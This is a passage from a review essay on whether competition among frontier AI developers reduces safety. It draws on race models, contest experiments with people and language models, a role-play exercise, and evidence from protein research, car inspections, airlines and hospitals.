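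This seems to contradict Armstrong's finding that open information can make a race more dangerous, but that finding comes from a model in which teams choose only once. A team that learns its rival is close behind can respond only by taking more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep adjusting, so a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up.

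### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between one developer slowing down and all of them slowing down. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety research and decides how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

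Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later stage less dangerous. Slowing down leaves more time to learn before the most dangerous stages, but it also means more months of exposure on the way. In Gan's main case the first effect wins, with these results:

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
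| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule is the research share that would maximise the three developers' combined payoff, so even the slow path does not account for the public's losses. That share is 0.06%, which nearly halts capability research. The developers still finish because their total computing power doubles every six months.

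The difference arises because a developer loses more by waiting alone than by waiting with the others. If all three developers wait a month, they get their money a month later, which Gan counts as a loss of 0.25%, but their chances against one another don't change. A developer that waits alone loses the same 0.25% and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. It also removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%, compared with 0.25% under a common rule.

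When one developer alone adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint has a similar relative effect, since a developer that cuts its research share to 10% on its own gets 30% of the benefit of a common rule at that level.

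Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about one firm's example. In their model, rivals should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to doing so. In Gan's model, if one of two developers slows down slightly, the other always slows too. With three or four developers, the response depends on how large the prize is compared with what a losing developer keeps. Rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that amount with three developers, or more than eight times with four, and speed up if it is smaller. In the main case with three developers, the prize is exactly three times that amount, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals, although a large one does slow them.

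Gan also finds a second way to reach the pace of the common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all of the hazard its research added. In practice, developers publish late and incompletely. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model does not account for.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% and the 18 months are judgments, not predictions, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% research share in a race is also an assumption. Gan sets the weight of the contest, meaning how much a head start improves a developer's chance of the prize, so that racing developers choose exactly 50%. The resulting weight is large, giving a developer a year ahead of a rival 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning. The model therefore shows how strongly competition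 would have to push developers for them to race at that speed under so much danger, but it can't be evidence that they do race.

The contest and each developer's disregard for the hazard it imposes on the others both raise the chance of catastrophe. Gan separates these forces by removing one at a time. Removing the contest first cuts the chance from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if the developers first start counting all the hazard they cause, the chance drops to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. Because the forces multiply each other, no single percentage measures the contest's share.

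The contest matters less when the danger is lower. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The contest accounts for either 69% or 20% of the difference between the two figures, depending on the order in which the contributions are calculated.

Gan's method fails in some cases because no contest weight leads developers to choose 50%. This happens when the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. In the low-risk case, impatience and disregard for others' losses push developers past 50% even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 10%. Those answers don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the right figure for the model may be higher. Still, anyone who accepts a figure in that range can't use the model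 to blame the contest.

As in the earlier models, there is risk compensation: developers race harder when they do more safety research, which offsets some of the benefit. If all three developers raise safety research's share of computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. Under a common rule, the same 25% share would give a 4.1% chance. Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on safety audits, to slow the race, because the accord sets no speed limit and each developer would still gain as much from speeding up.

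### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Martin described the companies' position in September 2026 as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. The example from Choi and colleagues fits this description when the early firm keeps 70% of the market.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that a serious enough risk of catastrophe changes the game. Suppose that two sides can each build a superhuman AI or hold back. Winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9 to both. If neither side builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. One side's expected payoffs are then:

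| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | It builds alone | It holds back alone | Both build |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −1.40 | −0.45 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −2.60 | −1.80 |

At a 5% chance of catastrophe, this is a prisoner's dilemma, since building is better whatever the other side does. At 20%, a side that expects the other to hold back prefers to hold back too. The change comes when the chance is high enough that building alone is no longer worthwhile. If a catastrophe is d times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 1/(1 + d), which is 10% for d = 9 and 1% for d = 99.

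Above that level the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Both sides holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both sides building. The essay is right that mutual restraint can then last without penalties, but restraint is in each side's interest only if it expects the other to hold back too. If the other side builds, holding back leaves a side 0.80 worse off than building in the 20% case. The catastrophe lowers the payoff from either choice by the same 1.80, so its size doesn't affect the comparison. Tan's *The Suicide Region* makes the same point with a model in which a shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision and the race continues.

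The more a side would lose by coming second, the more it needs to trust the other to hold back. In the 20% case, with losing worth −1, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is worth −3, that threshold rises to 62%. Fear of a rival's victory therefore makes the equilibrium in which both hold back harder to reach, but it doesn't turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

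Both sides also have to believe in the danger. If one puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 2%, the sceptic prefers to build regardless of what the other side does. The worried side can see this, so it builds too.

A large hazard makes restraint worthwhile regardless of what the rival does only if a side's own system adds to the danger. Suppose the loser's system can also cause a catastrophe, with the same 20% chance as the winner's and independently of it. If both sides build, the total chance is now 36%, and each side's payoff falls to −3.24. Holding back alone still gives −2.60, so a side does better to hold back even if its rival is certain to build.

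The risks from the two systems may not be independent. If both have the same flaw, the second adds no danger and the game is a stag hunt again. The essay assumes that the first superhuman system stops any later one from mattering. That seems less likely when developers release models so close together, though similar methods may limit how much danger each additional system adds.

Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt matters because the remedies differ. Players in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties or a binding rule, since each gains by cheating even when it trusts the others. Gan's developers are in this position because if all of them voluntarily adopted the slow pace, each would gain by speeding up. Players in a stag hunt mainly need to be sure that the others are holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's firms are in this situation in the middle range when they can observe each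 other.

The four economic models compare as follows:

| Model | What it varies | Effect of rivalry on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Number of firms and resources per firm | Lowers it: with more firms, a larger share of resources goes to speed |
| Choi and colleagues | Chance that a product is unsafe, first-mover advantage, correlation and quality of tests | Lowers it when the risk is moderate, can delay releases when the risk is higher, and has no effect when it is very high |
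| Fudenberg and Koh | Hazard, speed of safety progress and delay before rivals see progress | No effect when the hazard is low; can lower it when the hazard is middling; no effect when the hazard is high and firms start at the safety threshold |
| Gan | Number of developers, weight of the contest and whether a rule binds one or all | Lowers it by speeding up development, with the share for safety research fixed |

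## Experiments with people and language models

The mathematical models predict what players would do if they always chose, or gradually learned to choose, the option with the highest payoff. Experiments show what people do. Economists have run contests for small cash prizes and compared how people behave under stronger and weaker competition. In the experiment that most resembles an AI race, participants chose between speed and safety, but each had only one rival.

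### Contests with two players or four

Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, tested whether competition makes people take risks that can't help them. In their experiment, 192 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway played 15 rounds of a contest. Players started each round with 100 units and could bet any number of them in a lottery. The lottery had a 20% chance of paying four times the bet, and otherwise the player lost the bet. Whoever had the most units at the end of the round won a cash prize, and the others won nothing.

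The best bet is zero. In a group of four, a player who bets less than the other three wins unless one of them wins the lottery, which leaves a 51% chance (0.8³). The player who bets the most has to win the lottery to come first, and so has only a 20% chance. Most students bet anyway:

| Contest | Average bet | Bets of zero | Bets of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two players | 17.8 | 63% | 6% |
| Four players | 36.7 | 28% | 12% |
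| Four players who learn the winner's total | 50.5 | 20% | 30% |

Going from two players to four doubled the average bet, an increase of a little over half a standard deviation of the individual bets. The difference was not statistically significant in the first round, but it grew as the students gained experience. By the last round, 75% of the students in two-player contests bet nothing, compared with 28% in four-player contests.

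Eriksen and Kvaløy kept the best strategy the same in every contest, but a mistake reduced a player's chance of winning by less in larger contests. If everyone else bets nothing, placing a bet cuts that chance from 50% to 20% with two players, but only from 25% to 20% with four. Some of the extra betting may therefore have occurred because players had less reason to learn the best strategy.

The effect of feedback doesn't have this problem, because learning the winner's total doesn't change anyone's chances. Feedback still raised the average bet from 37 to 51. Players bet more after a round in which the winner had a high total. But when they saw a winner with exactly 100 units, who must have bet nothing, they became more likely to bet nothing too. In the mathematical models, open information can make a race safer or more dangerous. In this contest it had both effects, but on balance it led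 players to take more risk.

How often people see their results may also affect how much risk they take. Several earlier experiments found that people take less risk with investments when they evaluate them more often. *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2014) found the opposite tendency among people whose pay depended on a tournament.

These contests are fairly good evidence that stronger competition can make people take more risk. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a lost bet harmed nobody and the students could not give up speed to be more careful.

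### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a version of Han's earlier race game with people. They recruited participants online, paired them at random and asked each to play a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps.

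Unsafe also paid more in each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

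The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. So fast development leaves both players slightly better off at the lowest level of risk, but much worse off at the other two.

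Even at 90%, an Unsafe choice in this game isn't necessarily reckless. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe in one of nine rounds wins by half a step and has only a 10% chance of a setback. That player can expect about 99 units instead of 59.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict their choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels.

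After seeing this, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison. However, 69% of the participants in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, and the difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks.

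People also behaved less predictably than theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han built a mathematical model of the game in which players copy strategies that earn more. With its main settings, the model predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle level and 2% at the highest. It came close to the data only when they made players copy success weakly and try strategies at random more often, so the fit is modest support for the theory behind the model.

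### Matching a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made after the first round. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. A positive coefficient means that Unsafe becomes more likely. They ran the full version twice, with and without the participant's choice in the first round:

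| Factor | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
| Each step of lead over the rival | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |

The coefficients for the rival's choice apply to a participant who had just chosen Safe. A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. The coefficients for position apply when both players had just chosen Safe. With a coefficient of −0.296, being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 57%.

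Despite the paper's title, the evidence that people respond to a rival's unsafe play is stronger than the evidence that falling behind makes them less safe. The effect of position is significant at the 5% level only in the version that includes the first-round choice, and only barely. The effect also depends on what the players did in the previous round. When both had chosen Unsafe, the coefficients in that version add up to +0.205 per step, so players who were further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. This may be because Unsafe play moves people ahead, so the leaders include many who were inclined to play that way from the start.

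The type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others. In that analysis, the coefficient for the rival's last choice falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) and the one for position is −0.286 (p = 0.064), so both fall just short of significance at the 5% level. The drop in the first coefficient suggests that some of the apparent copying reflects differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these figures as the effect of one round's choice on the next.

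People also match their rivals outside races, often copying each other's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. Still, if developers behave the same way, one company's decision to cut corners could spread to others even if none of them likes taking risks. A decision to take more care could also spread.

The experiment shows how people behave within a race. Its main limit is that every participant had a rival and the same prize for winning, so it cannot show whether a race makes people less safe. It also cannot separate how much of the 56% comes from competition and how much from the higher pay for Unsafe choices in every round. Testing this would take another group whose members develop the same technology alone or gain less from finishing first.

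A setback also affected only the winner, who lost their earnings, so the experiment leaves out the harm to rivals and outsiders that makes an AI race worrying. Participants often chose Unsafe even though they alone would bear the loss, but they could lose at most a few pounds.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game. Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rates for the models were 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

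The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. Pham and colleagues give these shares of Unsafe choices for five of them, which can be set beside the human results after the first round:

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
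| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the level of risk, choosing Unsafe nearly every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. That is a sensible policy for two players who act alike, because always choosing Unsafe earns them slightly more than always choosing Safe when the risk is 10% and far less when it is 90%.

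GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it played differently. When Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model to predict each player's next move, the rival's last choice supplied 48% of the predictive weight for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while every Claude Opus 5 game fit one of two.

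Pham and colleagues told some models how much appetite for risk the company's head had, using a six-level scale. This description could affect how the models played more than any other factor. Moving from the most cautious level to the boldest raised Unsafe play by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for risk had almost no connection with how they played.

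The races with three to five players come closer to testing the effect of competition, but Pham and colleagues ran them with only two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players.

GPT-5.4-nano's 84% with three players isn't directly comparable to its 54% with two, because the study had no matching two-player test. Adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and made the prompt longer. With only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, Pham and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of more rivals.

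Pham and colleagues call all their results exploratory, partly because a model can give a valid answer without understanding the game. They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models may understand the game much better, but they weren't given the same checks.

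When Pham and colleagues replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q, Qwen's play depended on which letter stood for which choice, even though the game was the same. They describe these tests as small pilots whose results hold only for the models, prompts and settings they used.

For these reasons, the experiment is weak evidence about how competition affects companies. It is more useful to researchers considering language models as stand-ins for people, because it shows that a model can match the human average and still respond to rivals very differently than people do.

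### Playing companies and governments

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report much less controlled evidence from 43 sessions of a role-play exercise called Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two states, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses its policies and how to use its AI researchers, and can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

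In the game, one unsafe AI system is enough to give everyone a bad ending. The experiments with Safe and Unsafe choices have no such shared hazard. Several teams often build the most advanced AI in the last turn. Each team then rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe, and the facilitator judges how much the team's safety work has improved the odds.

Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. The other groups came from universities, think tanks, training courses, AI companies and insurers, among others. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. In at least ten games, such professionals made up more than half of the players.

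Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when all research was public, the companies almost always ended up in a race. In most games, states raced through companies they backed, and in a large minority they raced against each other directly. Players running companies often stressed safety to governments but gave it low priority in their own decisions. These findings are the facilitators' impressions rather than counts. The facilitators filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games.

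The frequency of races in the game is weak evidence about the real world, because the game is about a race. Its designers wrote the rules so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. Players also had a few hours, a goal to reach and nothing real to lose, so they may have raced because it made a better game. The study had no version of the game without rivals for comparison.

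A facilitated game is better at showing how a plan could fail. Players usually managed to cooperate only when a government stepped in, by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it. Agreements made in a hurry near the end often broke down, sometimes leading to cyberattacks or military conflict. In one example, the team playing Microsoft signed a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research was complete, then kept advancing it in secret. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing likewise fails if a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The best outcomes came when players started building trust early and agreed on strict ways to check compliance, but the ending still usually depended on a roll of the dice.

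## Competition and safety in other industries

No known study compares AI developers that faced more or less competition for reasons unrelated to safety. Economists have tried similar comparisons in other fields, with varying success. Biologists seem to do hastier work on proteins that other teams are likely to pursue, and garages are more likely to pass polluting cars on emissions tests when they have rivals nearby. English hospitals, however, seem to have saved more lives once they had to compete for patients.

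### Races to solve a protein

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and whoever publishes a shape first gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result still get some credit, but they receive 21% fewer citations and are less likely to publish in a top journal.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether this reward for being first leads to careless work. They studied 20,434 proteins whose shape a team had solved for the first time and deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Every entry has several quality scores, which measure how sharp the experimental data are and how well the proposed shape fits them. The scores don't depend on anyone's opinion of the work or on how important the protein is.

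Because Hill and Stein couldn't assign rivals to teams at random, they relied on the fact that important proteins attract more teams. They estimated each protein's importance by predicting how often other papers would cite its structure, using only what biologists could have known in advance, such as the organism the protein comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

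Teams raced each other on about 10% of the important proteins, compared with 6% of the unimportant ones. They also finished the important proteins about two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years from collecting the data to depositing the result. The structures of the important proteins were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure into roughly the bottom quarter.

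The main threat to this result is that important proteins may be harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which is a fair guide to difficulty, shrinks the quality gap by only a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, whose mission is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to race. Their work on unimportant proteins is about as good as that of ordinary laboratories. Quality is lower for important proteins in both settings, but the drop is 0.4 standard deviations larger in ordinary laboratories.

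The 0.4 figure is a better estimate of the effect of competition than 0.7, as long as important proteins are harder by the same amount for both kinds of laboratory. Hill and Stein think 0.4 is probably too low, because the structural-genomics groups may also care a little about being first.

A more direct comparison gives less support, because structures that actually ended in a race took about five months less than the others but were of practically the same quality. Hill and Stein reply that biologists respond to the fear of a rival, and that observed races are a poor measure of that fear. This is plausible, but it means their main result depends on using importance as a stand-in for competition.

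They also tried using human proteins, which attract more interest because of their medical uses. These are 3.3 percentage points more likely to end in a race, and their quality is about 0.2 standard deviations lower. Taken literally, this would mean that going from no chance of a race to a guaranteed one lowers quality by seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Either the fear of rivals rises by much more than the number of actual races, or human proteins score lower for some other reason.

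A survey experiment avoids some of these problems. Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project seemed to researchers from several fields. Those who thought a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is good evidence that competition affects researchers' plans, though people don't always do what they say in surveys.

Most of the damage was temporary. Later teams usually produced better structures of the same proteins, so the main cost was paying for the work twice. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

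### Car inspections in New York and Chile

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test, which private garages carry out at a price the state sets. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that ought to fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

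"Customer-Driven Misconduct: How Competition Corrupts Business Practices" analyzes 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. The average pass rate was 93%, and each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised it by about 0.09 percentage points. This is a small effect, about one extra pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed.

The extra passes look like cheating because they occurred mostly among cars from model years 1996 to 2000, whose tests are easier for mechanics to manipulate. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate for these cars by 0.25 percentage points but made almost no difference for newer cars. Facilities in their first year also reacted more strongly to competition than established ones, perhaps because they had few regular customers and most new facilities closed within two years.

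Garages choose where to open, however, so areas with many garages may differ in other ways. Bennett and colleagues adjusted for the neighbourhood and for each car's model, age and mileage. They also looked at facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles and so can't lose customers. Competition should not affect these facilities, but their pass rate fell by about 0.8 points for each nearby garage. This counts against the idea that areas with many garages simply have cleaner cars, but it also suggests that location affects the results in some way the study doesn't capture.

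In Chile, the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market and sets their prices through public tenders. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) examines 13 markets where the government added firms, mostly because the number of cars had grown. These changes are better than New York's for measuring the effect of competition, because the new firms couldn't choose when and where to enter.

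Barahona and colleagues used more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare the same cars and the same firms before and after a rival arrived. A car's chance of passing the whole inspection at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions part alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so the firms failed about half as many polluting cars as before.

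Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the rival opened. Barahona and colleagues suggest that firms, which knew about the rival a year in advance, were building a reputation for easy passes. Some other change in those markets could also explain the rise, but it would have to affect the same cars at the same firms.

The effect was largest when a monopoly got its first rival, and further rivals added little. This may explain why the effect in New York was so small. A garage there with no competitor within 0.2 miles could still lose customers to a garage half a mile away, so Bennett and colleagues had few true monopolies to study. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where many firms compete, and also found almost no effect.

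Air pollution also rose by about 20% in the markets with a new firm, according to Barahona and colleagues. This figure is less certain than the change in pass rates, because an increase in cars could have both attracted the new firm and raised pollution. Barahona and colleagues also cite research from California that found that repairing cars after failed tests had no measurable effect on air quality.

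In the mathematical models of the AI race, developers can end up in a race that all of them dislike. Something similar seems to have happened to inspection firms in Chile. When two firms share a fixed number of customers at a fixed price, they gain nothing as a pair from being lenient, and both risk losing their licence. They would do better if both were strict, yet firms became lenient as soon as they had a rival. Barahona and colleagues conclude that it would be better to let firms compete for the right to be a market's only inspector, or to assign each driver to a particular station.

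Competition may also lead companies to cheat on tests of their own products. In research described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, Chopra and colleagues compared carmakers' real emissions with the legal standards and found more cheating where competition was fiercer. But carmakers choose which kinds of car to sell, so this is weaker evidence than the Chilean study.

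### Airline finances and drug deadlines

Competition can also affect safety indirectly, by leaving companies with less money to spend on it. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) used data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits in one year tended to have more accidents in the next, after accounting for how many flights they made and where they flew. The link was strongest among the small and medium-sized airlines in the sample.

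Rose measured profit rather than competition, and warned that the result was not an argument for or against deregulating the industry. Profits can fall because of fuel prices or a recession, and a badly run airline may be both unprofitable and unsafe. Accidents were also rare, averaging 1.3 a year per airline, with few of them fatal, so any effect is hard to measure precisely.

A later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that they were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% that profits differed from an airline's goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. Accidents therefore seem most likely when an airline is close to its target, which doesn't fit the simple view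 that poor companies neglect safety. A small saving may matter most when it decides whether a company meets its goal, though Madsen doubts that managers consciously trade safety for savings.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has deadlines for deciding whether a company may sell a new drug. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed the finding and was preparing a rebuttal, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*. Difficult cases may also take until the deadline, which would produce the same pattern without any rushing. The deadlines put pressure on the regulator, so the finding is evidence about hurried checks rather than about competition between companies.

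### Hospitals that compete for patients

The best-known evidence for the other side comes from England, where the National Health Service began giving patients a choice of hospital for planned treatment in 2006, while the government set the price each hospital received. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals with many potential rivals nearby to hospitals with few, before and after the change. Death rates fell more where there was more competition.

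The reform applied to the whole country at once, so the study relies on comparing places with more and less competition. Hospitals with many rivals are mostly in cities, and city hospitals could have improved faster for other reasons. The study also uses deaths after heart attacks, although patients rarely choose their hospital in an emergency. Competition could still have reduced those deaths by improving management throughout the hospital, but that effect is less direct than patients avoiding a dangerous ward.

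### Why the results differ

Hospitals and car inspections both had fixed prices, so the fixed price can't explain why competition helped in the first and did harm in the second. When companies can't compete on price, they compete on whatever else their customers want. In a review of airline safety after deregulation, Rose notes that economists had made the same argument about airlines, which competed on service when regulation kept them from competing on fares. A patient wants to survive, and the health service wants that too, but a driver wants a certificate even if the car pollutes too much.

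Competition can lower quality even when quality is visible. Drivers can tell which garages are lenient on inspections, and this makes the problem worse because they can choose those garages. Quality scores for protein structures are public, yet research teams still hurried, because better scores couldn't make up for losing the reward for being first.

Who suffers the harm seems to matter more. Inspectors in the Chilean study became more lenient about both emissions and mechanical faults. Pollution, which mostly harms other people, rose, but Barahona and colleagues found no effect on road accidents, which often harm the driver. They suggest that drivers learned about the faults during the inspection and repaired them later or drove more carefully. A small increase in accidents may also have gone undetected because accidents have so many causes.

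When buyers would suffer the harm but can't judge the risk, companies may hardly compete on safety. In a book chapter on airlines, Savage observes that safety is arguably their most important quality, but that they seldom compete on it openly. Market failures lead the main airlines to offer similar levels of safety instead of a range from cheap and risky to expensive and safe. Government rules limit how far an airline can cut its safety spending, and Rose points out that insurers and employees also have strong reasons to watch for cuts.

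The cases where outsiders can observe the effect of competition most directly compare with frontier AI as follows:

| | What the buyer can judge | Price | Who bears most of the harm | Quality under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Quality scores are public | No price; the reward is credit | Later researchers | Lower, but mostly repaired later |
| Car inspections | Whether the car passes | Fixed | Other people | Lower, especially with the first rival |
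| English hospitals | Some aspects of care | Fixed | The patient | Higher |
| Frontier AI | Usefulness and everyday errors, but not rare dangers | Free | Customers for everyday errors, everyone for a catastrophe | Unknown |

### How frontier AI compares

**Customers can judge some kinds of safety.** A company that uses a model to write software soon learns whether it follows instructions or deletes the wrong files. Competition should make models more reliable in these ways, as it seems to have made hospitals better. The same company has no practical way to find out whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon, or how it behaved in the developer's tests. The hospital result therefore gives little reason to expect competition to reduce risks that customers can't observe.

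Customers experience some safeguards mainly as an annoyance. If a model refuses to answer a security researcher's questions, the researcher can try another developer's model, just as a driver can try another garage. This gives developers a reason to loosen safeguards even when the refusal is right. Many refusals are mistakes, though, and competition to remove those makes a model better without making it more dangerous.

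AI developers set their own prices and already compete on price. A developer can charge more for a safer model if customers are willing to pay, whereas a Chilean inspector or an English hospital couldn't raise prices in this way. But spending on safety that customers can't see raises costs without attracting any of them. None of the studies here compares the same market under fixed and free prices, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

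**AI can harm customers, third parties and the developer itself.** Competition may help when the customer is harmed. When someone uses a model to attack a third party, car inspections are a closer comparison. Neither case includes a catastrophe that would also ruin the company responsible. Airlines are the closest comparison for that, because a crash can kill the crew and destroy the airline's reputation, but it doesn't usually bankrupt competitors.

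**No American agency has to approve a frontier model before its release** the way the FDA has to approve a drug. Developers test their own models and may invite outsiders to test them too. The inspection studies suggest that outside testing could weaken if developers can choose their testers and switch after a bad result. Having someone else assign the tester would prevent such switching, much like assigning drivers to inspection stations. The dispute over drug deadlines suggests that even an independent regulator may need protection from pressure to decide quickly.

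The comparison is less useful for predicting what would happen if the number of frontier developers changed. Chilean inspectors compete for drivers who want an easy pass, while the developers in Gan's model compete for a prize that gets harder to win with each additional rival, so there is no reason to expect the same pattern. In Chile, nearly all the damage occurred when an inspector gained a first rival. If AI worked the same way and one of the three leading companies left, the others would become only slightly more cautious. Gan's model instead predicts a much lower chance of catastrophe with two developers than with three.
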